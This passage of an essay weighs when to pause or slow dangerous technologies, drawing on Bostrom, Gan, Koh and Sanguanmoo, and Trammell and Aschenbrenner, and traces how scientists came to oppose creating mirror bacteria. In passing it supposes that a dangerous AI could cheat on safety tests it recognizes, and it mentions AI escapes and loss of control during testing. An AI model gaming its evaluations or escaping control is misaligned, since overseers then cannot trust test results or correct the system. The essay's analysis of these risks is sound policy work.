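Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady safety progress. Before anyone has AGI, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Once a system is ready, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

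He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his scenarios, it is often best to make AGI possible sooner than people otherwise would, and in most of them it is best to then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

The advice to be swift depends more on the moral view than the advice to be slow does, so someone can accept the case for a late pause without accepting the case for hurrying towards it. Suppose that five more years of development before AGI would reduce its risk from 26% to 20%. On the person-affecting view, it is better to go faster, because about 12% of people would die in those years. If the background risk is 0.5% a year, as it might be on the impersonal view, the extra five years are worth taking. With that background risk, they are still worth taking, but only just, if a pause at the end would halve the remaining risk.

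Hurrying is also risky because the pause might not happen. The developers would have to stop when the technology was most valuable and competition was probably at its fiercest. If they didn't, the world would have given up years of ordinary safety research for no benefit.

Using test results to decide when to launch is better than fixing the date in advance. In one version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how risky the system is, and seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely, with an average of 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the average to about 20% and one failure raises it to about 80%, even before anyone makes the system safer. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures. As Bostrom notes, tests are valuable only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.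 The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't cheat on the tests, which is doubtful if it can recognize them.

A medical breakthrough could also change the timing. Bostrom suggests that if researchers found, within five years, a cheap way to slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because people would face less risk of death over those 50 years than they now face over ten. People who want a longer delay for AI therefore have a reason to support ordinary research on ageing.

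### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless, so people refuse to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A pause also prolongs any dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

A delay could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water and decides "not today" each time. At every point, the people in charge may also be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades.

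The risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. Bostrom most favours a pause in which a leading developer uses up some of its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, though an exemption for national security could shift AI towards military uses. A worldwide ban avoids some of that danger, but it leaves nowhere for development to continue if the ban turns out to be a mistake. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects are level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking compliance.

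Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these ways a pause could fail, and some of them exclude each other. A pause can't both collapse because everyone ignores it and become a permanent ban. A long list of failures shows that the design of a pause matters, but it is little evidence about whether a well-designed one would do more harm than good. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research as a compromise.

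### Learning while moving slowly

A pause is an extreme way of slowing down. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who can also let a developer expand the use of a technology gradually. People learn about its dangers partly by using it more widely and partly by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. Wider use is risky because, in their model, nobody can scale it back, but waiting delays the benefits.

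Suppose a technology is worth +100 if it is safe and −200 if it isn't, and the chance it is safe is 80%. Introducing it fully today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = +40. If people wait a year and find out whether it is safe, the benefit falls to 90 but they can avoid the harm, so the value rises to 0.8 × 90 = +72. If they learn nothing by waiting, the value falls to 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 = +32. In that case they might try the technology for a year at a tenth of full scale. If this trial does a tenth of the harm and reveals any danger, it is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 20 = +68.

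Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator who doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly how far the developer's interests differ from society's. They show that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. It caps how far the developer may scale up the technology in each period, and the cap changes as evidence arrives. A developer that goes slower than the limit expects to learn something by waiting. Its caution doesn't harm society, because it gains more than society does from success or suffers less from failure. A developer that would go faster has to stop at the limit. Among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one a regulator would never want to abandon halfway.

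Even the best worst-case result can be bad, because the guarantee is only that society does at least as well as if the regulator had chosen the pace itself, using just what it knows. The model also has a single developer, so it leaves out the race incentives described in the previous section. A small trial is useful only if it does limited harm. Expanding the number of users slowly would not have prevented the escapes of 2026, which happened before any release.

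*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models risk as coming partly from each month that a laboratory operates a dangerous AI and partly from each advance to a stronger one. In this model, safety research reduces both risks. A pause stops the advances, but the existing AI remains dangerous while researchers study it.

A short pause reduces total risk if a month of research removes more future danger than keeping the current AI for that month adds. This is the waiting rule, with the unfinished technology as the source of background risk. When safety research achieves nothing, a slowdown can increase total risk. In one of Gan's cases, limiting the computing power used to advance AI raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at each dangerous stage.

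Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, getting from an AI that can do all software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months, and the chance of losing control on the way is 75%. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computing to safety, the chance falls to 15%. With ordinary amounts of safety research, pausing stops being worthwhile about two months before the end, when the current AI is already very dangerous and few advances remain.

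This seems to contradict Bostrom, who recommends a late pause. In his model the danger comes at launch, so researchers can study a finished system without risk. The accidents during AI tests favour Gan's assumption. But Gan finds that a later pause can be better if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the earlier knowledge becomes obsolete. The best time to begin is then just over nine months in, but the chance of catastrophe only falls to 27% instead of 30%. Even Gan's earliest pause starts after AI has automated software engineering, which is late by today's standards.

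The main difficulty is that nobody knows how productive safety research is. A regulator might promise to keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final AI's danger would be 57 times the ceiling without safety research. Even if all computing power went into safety, halving the danger would take 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

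A policy that does safety research first and then follows the usual development path can achieve both safety and a short delay if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. None of these figures is a measurement. Gan chose the assumed productivity to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that safety regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. But a regulator who promises both safety and a short delay is relying on some assumption about how productive safety research will be, even if no one has estimated it.

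### Early starts and stored-up hardware

One argument in the nanotechnology ladder for starting immediately was that a twenty-year project begun today would allow eight more years of preparation than a twelve-year project begun in ten years. This argument is weaker the more people would prepare before a project starts.

If each year of work before the project is worth a fraction *q* of a year during it, the early start allows 20 years of preparation and the late start allows the equivalent of 12 + 10*q*. The early start is therefore better only if *q* is below 0.8. This seems to hold for nanotechnology, which hardly anyone was preparing for, but it is less clear for a technology that already worries many researchers.

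The extra eight years also come at the beginning of the project, when researchers are still far from having the finished technology to study. If Bostrom is right that safety work on AI is most productive once a system is ready, most of the benefit comes from the last year or two, which both schedules include. This may be why he recommends a quick approach to AGI but wanted a long project for nanotechnology, where he made a different assumption about when preparation works.

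A second argument against delay is that hardware keeps improving. If developers stop training stronger AI while others keep making better chips, they will have more computing power when they resume. Bostrom calls this an overhang. Progress could then be sudden, and people would have had less experience with weaker systems. In an extreme case, a pause might last until someone could build superintelligence on an ordinary computer, and no government could control who did so.

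Gan's model shows how large the effect could be. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the laboratory then works twice as fast. If it pauses at the start, the remaining work takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the year's pause delays the final AI by only about five months.

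Surprisingly, this can make the pause safer. Even if safety research achieves nothing, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the laboratory spends the extra time with a relatively safe AI and then rushes through the dangerous stages. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the laboratory then spends the extra time with a dangerous AI.

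The result depends on each advance being equally dangerous at any speed. If a fast advance gives people less chance to notice and correct problems, rushing through the dangerous stages could be the worst thing to do, and the overhang would be a serious argument against pausing. Gan acknowledges this. The model also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate during a pause. Developers buy chips to train and run AI, so a long ban on training would probably discourage some of that investment, but a brief pause might hardly affect it if they could still serve customers. Limiting the growth of computing power itself would avoid most of the problem but would be harder to negotiate.

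### Differential technology development

Changing the order in which technologies arrive may be easier than stopping any of them. Bostrom introduced this idea in 2002 as "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. If the technological completion conjecture is true, a dangerous technology will eventually arrive, but defences against it could be developed first.

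Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea into a guide for governments and funders, and meant it to supplement broader oversight of innovation. They later renamed it in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024). They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. One of them, Anders Sandberg, gives examples in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*:

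| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | changes the risky technology itself | locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon |
| Defensive technology | protects people without changing it | ways to detect and contain a dangerous microbe |
| Substitute technology | provides the same benefit with less risk | clean energy in place of fossil fuels |

Deliberate support can change when a technology becomes available, as solar power shows. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments, so after ten doublings a module costs about a ninth as much. Early funding paid for some of the first doublings, while solar power was still uncompetitive. Encryption is a clearer case of developing technologies in the right order. Large quantum computers could break nearly all current codes, so researchers are trying to put resistant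 codes in place before anyone has such a computer.

The mechanism behind the unilateralist's curse also helps protective technologies, because a project needs only one willing funder to go ahead. If ten funders independently consider a good defensive project, and each has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all ten reject it is about 0.1%.

Slowing the dangerous technology is harder. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, or one body can decide. In 1995, for example, governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield. Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. The American government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because the code was easy to copy. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential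 Technological Development*, argues that Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans because some people evade them. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom's main example in 2002 was that superintelligence should be developed before nanotechnology, because superintelligence could make nanotechnology safer but not the other way round. He later used the same argument in his nanotechnology ladder.

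Suppose that each technology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe when it arrives, but that superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology to 1%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If superintelligence comes first, it is 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 89%, which cuts the total risk from 19% to about 11%, a reduction of more than two fifths.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the risk from superintelligence stays at 10%. Getting superintelligence first may mean getting it sooner, with less safety research. If hurrying raises the risk above about 18%, getting it first is no longer an advantage. Hurrying is also unnecessary if nanotechnology is still fifty years away, since people could delay superintelligence by twenty years and still have it first. The argument favours faster AI only if the two technologies are likely to arrive close together,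 and otherwise it mainly favours slower nanotechnology.

The argument for developing superintelligence first also assumes that superintelligence would help defenders more than attackers. Nielsen thinks this is far from obvious. If superintelligence helped attackers more and raised the risk from nanotechnology to 20%, the chance of surviving both would fall to 72%, and nanotechnology should come first. Sandberg adds that there may be dangers that even superintelligence can't handle.

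Nielsen suspects that few people today would describe work on superintelligence as a way to reduce risk. In 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, but now more worry about AI. He wonders whether people fear whichever technology they hear most about, and judge other technologies by how they might help protect against it. Yet he now finds it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop some of its defences.

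### Telling safe technologies from dangerous ones

Nielsen's doubts go well beyond nanotechnology. He gives five examples of technologies that informed people confidently classify in opposite ways:

- The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack lets a country devastate another, but it can also deter the attack.
- A missile shield protects a country, but it might tempt that country to strike first.
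- Connecting brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or help companies and governments control them.
- Vaccines prevent disease, but an attacker could vaccinate its own side and release the disease.
- Geoengineering could limit global warming, or let one country disrupt another's rainfall.

Bostrom has listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, while Nielsen expects that surveillance would increase risk by default. Nielsen also thinks some research meant to make AI safe has plausibly made AI arrive sooner.

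Experts can miss the military use of a discovery even when finding it is their job. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar waves. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to build stealth bombers.

Sandberg accepts that such predictions are often unreliable, but he thinks some are easy enough to act on. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, people could tell that it would be more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. A protective technology is most likely to work if it acts directly on the problem and people can easily tell whether it has succeeded.

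That is a reasonable answer to part of Nielsen's objection. His hardest cases involve rivals who respond to each other, or technologies with many uses. A better method of screening orders for dangerous DNA has a much narrower purpose. It could still have side effects, such as encouraging people to make their own DNA, but a funder can be far more confident about it than about superintelligence. However, the technologies that could affect risk most also tend to have the most uses, so a cautious funder may be left with many small improvements.

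Nielsen recommends that several independent groups assess each technology and reassess it regularly. He also points out that markets already favour safety when customers can see the danger. After three Comet airliners crashed in their first year of service, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on people other than the customer. Public and charitable money for protective technology is most likely to make a difference in those cases.

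### Faster growth and total risk

All of this assumes that someone can favour one technology over another. But many policies, such as general research funding, speed up nearly all technologies. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that this general speed-up can lower the total risk of an existential catastrophe, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

Part of their reason is that faster development shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. The other part is that, as in Jones's model, people value survival more relative to extra consumption as they get richer, so they become willing to give up more income for safety. Risk may therefore rise with technology at first and then fall, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for inequality. As Clancy explains, faster growth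 can be worth a higher annual risk because it brings the safer period closer.

Suppose people face a 0.2% annual risk until they are four times as rich, and then pay for enough safety to remove it. At 2% growth, reaching that level of wealth takes 69 years, and the total risk is about 13%. At 3% growth, it takes 46 years, and the total risk falls to about 9%. But if the faster growth also raises the annual risk to 0.3%, the total is again about 13%, and any larger increase makes faster growth more dangerous than slower growth.

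When to develop a dangerous technology depends mainly on whether the risk comes from time or from the technology itself. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and a reader's comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that faster growth would then just mean drawing the same balls sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this, and *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, quotes their statement that bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves the risk from them unchanged. But if doing the experiments faster makes each one more dangerous, growth adds to the risk. They still find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is positive as long as there is any background risk, and the abstract of the latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), says that this rate "may easily be high".

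This is a good argument against treating stagnation as safe, but weaker evidence that the world should grow faster than it does now. The argument depends on people spending their extra wealth on safety, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop them. A rich country may be willing to pay for its own safety but still race a rival. The same paper warns that if developers fix an AI's values before they recognize the danger, people may not get the chance to use their wealth to correct the mistake.

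The 2024 paper also limits its claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all kinds of technology alike. General growth also speeds up vaccines, monitoring and safety research, whereas faster progress in a single dangerous technology outpaces the defences against it. The comment that brought up the urn also cites Yudkowsky's argument that even general growth isn't neutral for AI, because unsafe AI benefits more than safe AI from extra computing power and from having more people work on it at once. If he is right, a funder who wants growth to reduce risk would have to spend extra on AI safety just to preserve the current balance between safe and unsafe AI.

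## How crucial considerations are found

Philosophers and economists worked out most of the arguments so far while thinking about dangerous technologies in general. But some of the researchers who helped establish the argument against mirror bacteria had been trying to build them, and changed their minds before anyone succeeded.

### Why researchers wanted mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, a property called chirality, or handedness. All known life makes its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. Molecules in living things recognize each other largely by shape, so a mirror-image molecule often doesn't fit where the usual one would. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but their bodies can't use it. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should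 avoid creating it*, someone patented it decades ago as a calorie-free sweetener, but it cost too much to produce.

Mirror-image molecules can be useful medicines for the same reason. Enzymes can't easily break them down and they provoke little immune response, so they can last longer in the body. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids.

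A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules, and researchers hoped to use such bacteria to produce new drugs. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* adds that mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that sometimes ruin industrial fermentation by infecting the bacteria used in it. Researchers were also curious about how life works and how it began.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia for four days to think of ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said that everybody at the meeting thought the idea was "cool" (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). That year, the foundation awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely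 deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the recipients. Public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

### How they changed their minds

When chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, others at Purdue University briefly pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by ordinary life if they escaped from a laboratory. David Relman, a microbe and infectious disease specialist at Stanford, recalls that the argument seemed almost purely theoretical at the time. In Bostrom's terms, the argument was a crucial consideration component, because it mattered only if someone could make such an organism.

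By 2019 that was more likely, but few people could see it. Glass told Ornes that chemists did not know how close synthetic biologists were to building cells, and that biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. Nobody had seriously examined the old worry about immunity either. The meeting in Virginia included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists.

The same year, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror life. Esvelt had pioneered a way to spread genetic changes through whole wild populations, and then argued for strict safeguards on it. He read about how microbes grow, what eats them and how bodies fight them, and came to fear that infections with mirror bacteria would be unstoppable. He wasn't an expert in all of these fields, so in February 2022 he explained the argument to Relman over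 dinner, hoping Relman would find a mistake in it.

Relman didn't find one. He asked ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew well, and something in the argument was new to each of them. He then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak and a group that included Adamala to look for a convincing case that mirror life would *not* wipe out humanity. They asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat. CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* describes a Stanford event at which Relman said that after several years they had found no fatal flaw.

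Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried when he first heard the argument in 2024. Mammals can make antibodies against a molecule of almost any shape, so he saw no reason a mirror image would be a problem. Then he looked more closely at what happens before the body makes antibodies. The cells that detect invaders and set off the response use receptors that are handed, so they might not recognize a mirror bacterium at all.

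*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out the group's conclusions in *Science* that December, alongside a 299-page technical report. Most of its 38 authors, who included Esvelt, Relman, Szostak, Hand and Glass, had been sceptical at first.

They concluded that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In experiments, for example, mirror-image proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host, and one species might infect a very wide range of hosts.

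Mirror bacteria would also have few natural enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, which Szostak called "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Many organisms that eat bacteria might not be able to eat mirror bacteria. The authors could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

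They doubted that containment would hold. Scientists could design the bacteria to depend on a substance that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. Other people could also copy the work and leave the safeguard out. Medicines and other countermeasures might protect some places, but nobody could use them to protect every living thing.

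Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even contained ones, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support work aimed at creating them, and governments to consider laws against it. But they did not want new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules or into synthetic cells of ordinary handedness.

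The paper did not put a probability on the catastrophe. Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of its authors, said they lacked the information for a definitive estimate, according to IFLScience. They could still make a firm recommendation because they had also changed their minds about the benefits. Other methods can make the useful mirror molecules, so mirror bacteria would add little.

Whether other methods could supply the benefit matters as much as the danger. In the invented example of a technology worth +10 if it works and −500 if it causes a catastrophe, building it breaks even at a 1.96% chance of catastrophe. If other methods could supply nine tenths of the benefit, building it would add only 1, and the break-even chance would fall to about 0.2%. With those numbers, someone could be 99% sure that mirror bacteria aren't dangerous and still agree that nobody should build them.

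James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to study the risk, told 80,000 Hours that this makes mirror life unlike AI or nuclear technology, where the possible benefits are also massive. He expects no strong commercial pressure to create mirror life. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage and were already in use when experts raised the alarm. Such a lopsided case is encouraging for mirror bacteria, but it is a poor guide to how easily people would give up a technology they badly wanted.

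### What the sceptics dispute

David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger, though he found the technical report more reasoned. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he wanted a deeper discussion of how the immune system could respond, of the complicated traits that microbes need to cause disease, and of the many drugs that might help. Other critics point out that some carbohydrates already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in dangerous microbes, and that the immune system can recognize both.

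Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

Adamala and colleagues agree with Ellington that mirror bacteria would find less to eat, but think that having few predators might make up for it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to observe. Perrin's point about drugs is less persuasive. Doctors can't treat every wild plant and animal, and The Straits Times notes that even mirror-image antibiotics would work much less well without help from the immune system.

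Some sceptics are arguing about when mirror organisms could be made. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says that they are far beyond present-day science. One expert interviewed for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making such an organism. If that is right, a ban on creating mirror organisms would sacrifice almost nothing. The timing argument is therefore much better as a case against restricting other research to prevent them than as a case against the ban itself.

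The debate was partly funded by an organization that looks for catastrophic risks and is therefore more likely than most to find them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Esvelt's early work and helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject in September 2025. But Adamala and Glass gave up a project they had looked forward to for years, which people seldom do to please a funder. The workshop also included sceptics. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists a participant's comments that evidence for assessing the threat is lacking and that opinions vary.

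### Where to draw the line

Both sides want to keep the useful molecules, so in practice they disagree about how close to a living organism research should go. Adamala and others want research to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the structure that builds a cell's proteins. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can. He sees a fundamental gap between a mirror ribosome and a living organism, but Adamala thinks getting from one to the other would be fairly straightforward. Although Ellington has doubts about the danger, he told the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

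Here the size of the danger matters more, because the medicines are a real benefit. If mirror ribosomes were worth +10 and a catastrophe −500, developing the ribosomes would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a catastrophe by less than two percentage points. But Zhu can count only the benefit that ribosomes add to existing methods. If chemists could make most of the same medicines without them, at greater expense, that benefit might be +2, and the limit would be 0.4 percentage points.

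Five scholars, including the sociologist John Evans, have proposed "stop and think" lines, at which researchers would pause and decide together whether to go on. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that this is an excellent procedure for legitimate researchers but does not account enough for people who would create mirror organisms to cause a catastrophe. Such people would ignore the lines and might use whatever other researchers had published before pausing. A line that guards against misuse therefore has to come earlier than one that guards only against accidents.

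Governments and funders have mostly acted on the part that nearly everyone accepts. In March 2026 the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating it. In July the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But The Straits Times points out that no binding global ban exists and that many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work. Scientists who met in Singapore in late September still had not agreed on where research should stop.

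*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) advised the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. This advice rejects the argument that a country should build a technology because someone else will build it anyway. Rejecting that argument seems right for mirror bacteria, because a second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first, whereas a nuclear weapon might deter a rival from using its own.

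The think tank RAND published both that strategy and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which followed in November. According to the guide, mirror life does not yet exist, but scientists might be able to develop it in 10 to 30 years. Matthew Nicotra co-wrote the guide and also signed the *Science* article, so the guide is not an independent check on it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be working on mirror organisms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued, however, that a sufficiently powerful AI could make the 10-to-30-year wait considerably shorter.

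### The Asilomar meeting

Biologists had halted their own research before. In 1975, geneticists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of putting genetic material from one organism into another. Some feared that a microbe with dangerous new traits might escape from a laboratory. The group agreed to hold off until safety guidelines were in place, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment.

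The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that Asilomar, often remembered as a model of scientific self-government, was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. Technical questions dominated, and nobody gave a talk on who the technology would affect. According to Campos, the participants began to set guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability and laboratory leaks. As with the immunologists and mirror bacteria, people from another profession raised a problem the researchers had not been dealing with.

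At Asilomar, researchers already had the technique and wanted to know how to use it safely, and the safer experiments could teach them something about the riskier ones. Mirror-life researchers had to decide whether to make the organism at all, because Adamala and her colleagues think even the first living mirror bacterium might be too dangerous. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Adamala says that scientists usually act only after something has happened, but that with mirror life, "If we wait for this, it will already be too late."

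### Searching on purpose

It was partly luck that someone at Open Philanthropy proposed looking into mirror life. But the history suggests how a team could search for crucial considerations deliberately.

A team can write down its goal and every assumption that has to be true for the project to serve that goal. Then, for each assumption, it can ask what discovery would reverse the decision. As far as anyone has reported, the people who met in 2019 made no such list, but one might have looked like this.

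| Assumption behind the project | What would reverse the decision | What Adamala and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria would provide valuable drugs | Other methods could provide nearly all of them | They can |
| Escaped bacteria would die out | They could find food, and little would eat them | Survival is plausible |
| Bodies could fight off an infection | Immune systems would fail to detect it | Likely for many defences |
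| Laboratories could contain the bacteria | Accidents or evolution would defeat the safeguards | Safeguards lower the risk but don't remove it |
| Others would use the methods responsibly | Someone could leave out the safeguards | Nobody could prevent this permanently |

The last four assumptions support each other. If the bacteria would die outside a laboratory, it matters much less whether the laboratory leaks. A team that examined the assumptions one at a time could therefore dismiss each problem by relying on the next safeguard. It needs to ask whether a single fact could defeat several safeguards at once. Reversed handedness might protect the bacteria from predators, immune defences and most antibiotics together.

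Noticing what should be on the list is harder than writing it. Nobody writes down a belief like "people can fight off infections", because it has always been true. The row about immunity looks obvious only in hindsight.

Bostrom recommends settling whether something is good or bad before asking how much anyone can do about it. Participants in the 2019 meeting did the reverse. They agreed that mirror bacteria were exciting and recommended funding tools and preliminary experiments, and many of them asked only years later whether the bacteria would be good for the world. Asking first takes less money and work. It also avoids a conflict of interest, because researchers who have built a laboratory around a project have more to lose by concluding that it is harmful.

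This advice has limits, because someone could spend years working out the sign of things she will never influence. The sign can also depend on who is acting, as it did when "we" changed meaning on the nanotechnology ladder. The order makes most sense when work is about to begin and would be hard to undo.

The team also needs people who study what the technology could harm, not just people who could build it. Immunologists, ecologists and two plant scientists from The Sainsbury Laboratory eventually co-wrote the *Science* article. If each of 30 synthetic biologists independently has a 1% chance of noticing a problem with immunity, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%. The true figure is probably lower, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. One immunologist with a 50% chance of noticing the problem is more likely to catch it than all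 30 synthetic biologists together.

But one immunologist might also have reassured everyone, as Hand's first reaction shows. He changed his mind only when he worked through the whole process, so a quick opinion from him in 2019 might have satisfied whoever asked. An expert's brief answer to an unfamiliar question can be worse than no answer, because it makes people stop asking.

Finally, the team should have someone argue the opposite of whatever it has come to believe. Relman's group believed that mirror bacteria were dangerous, so they asked experts to show that they were not. How much they learned from the lack of a refutation depends on how good the search was. Suppose there was an even chance at the start that the argument contained a fatal flaw. If the experts would have found a flaw 80% of the time, their failure to find one lowers the chance to

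0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If they would have found it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 41%. Asking more people from the same field hardly improves these odds, but asking people from new fields might. Someone who sincerely disagrees, as Ellington and Perrin do, will probably also search harder than a colleague who has agreed to act as a critic.

### Signposts

This procedure suits a single project. For broader questions about humanity's future, where nobody can trace all the consequences of an action, Bostrom suggested looking for "signposts". A signpost is a quantity, such as the speed of progress in a technology, that helps people judge many different actions once they know whether more of it is good or bad. He compared signposts to the rough indicators used in chess, such as how many pieces each side has left and how safe the kings are. A player can't calculate to the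 end of the game, so she looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and judges the resulting position by these indicators.

A useful signpost has to be "visible from afar", meaning that people can tell fairly easily whether an action increases or reduces it. They also need strong reasons for their view of whether more of it is good or bad. These requirements tend to conflict, so a good signpost is a compromise between them. More expected value is certainly good, but working out whether an action produces it is the original problem. The number of people in a room is easy to count, but it is hard to say whether the world would be better with more of them there.

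In a tentative list from 2014, Bostrom favoured faster progress on controlling AI and on biologically enhancing human intelligence, and more international peace and cooperation. He wanted AI itself to arrive somewhat later than it otherwise would, and the leading AI project to be years ahead of the next one so that it could slow down near the end without being overtaken. He also thought synthetic biology "looks bad", though he admitted he had not considered it carefully.

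The work on mirror bacteria suggests that synthetic biology is too broad to be a good signpost. It includes both producing malaria drugs and creating mirror organisms, so it is unclear whether progress in the field is good or bad overall. Progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism is much more clearly bad, but it is hard to recognize early because the same experiment may lead towards either a medicine or an organism. A mirror ribosome would be easy to recognize, which is part of its appeal as a red line, but Adamala and Zhu disagree about whether building one would be good or bad overall.

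### What a study is worth

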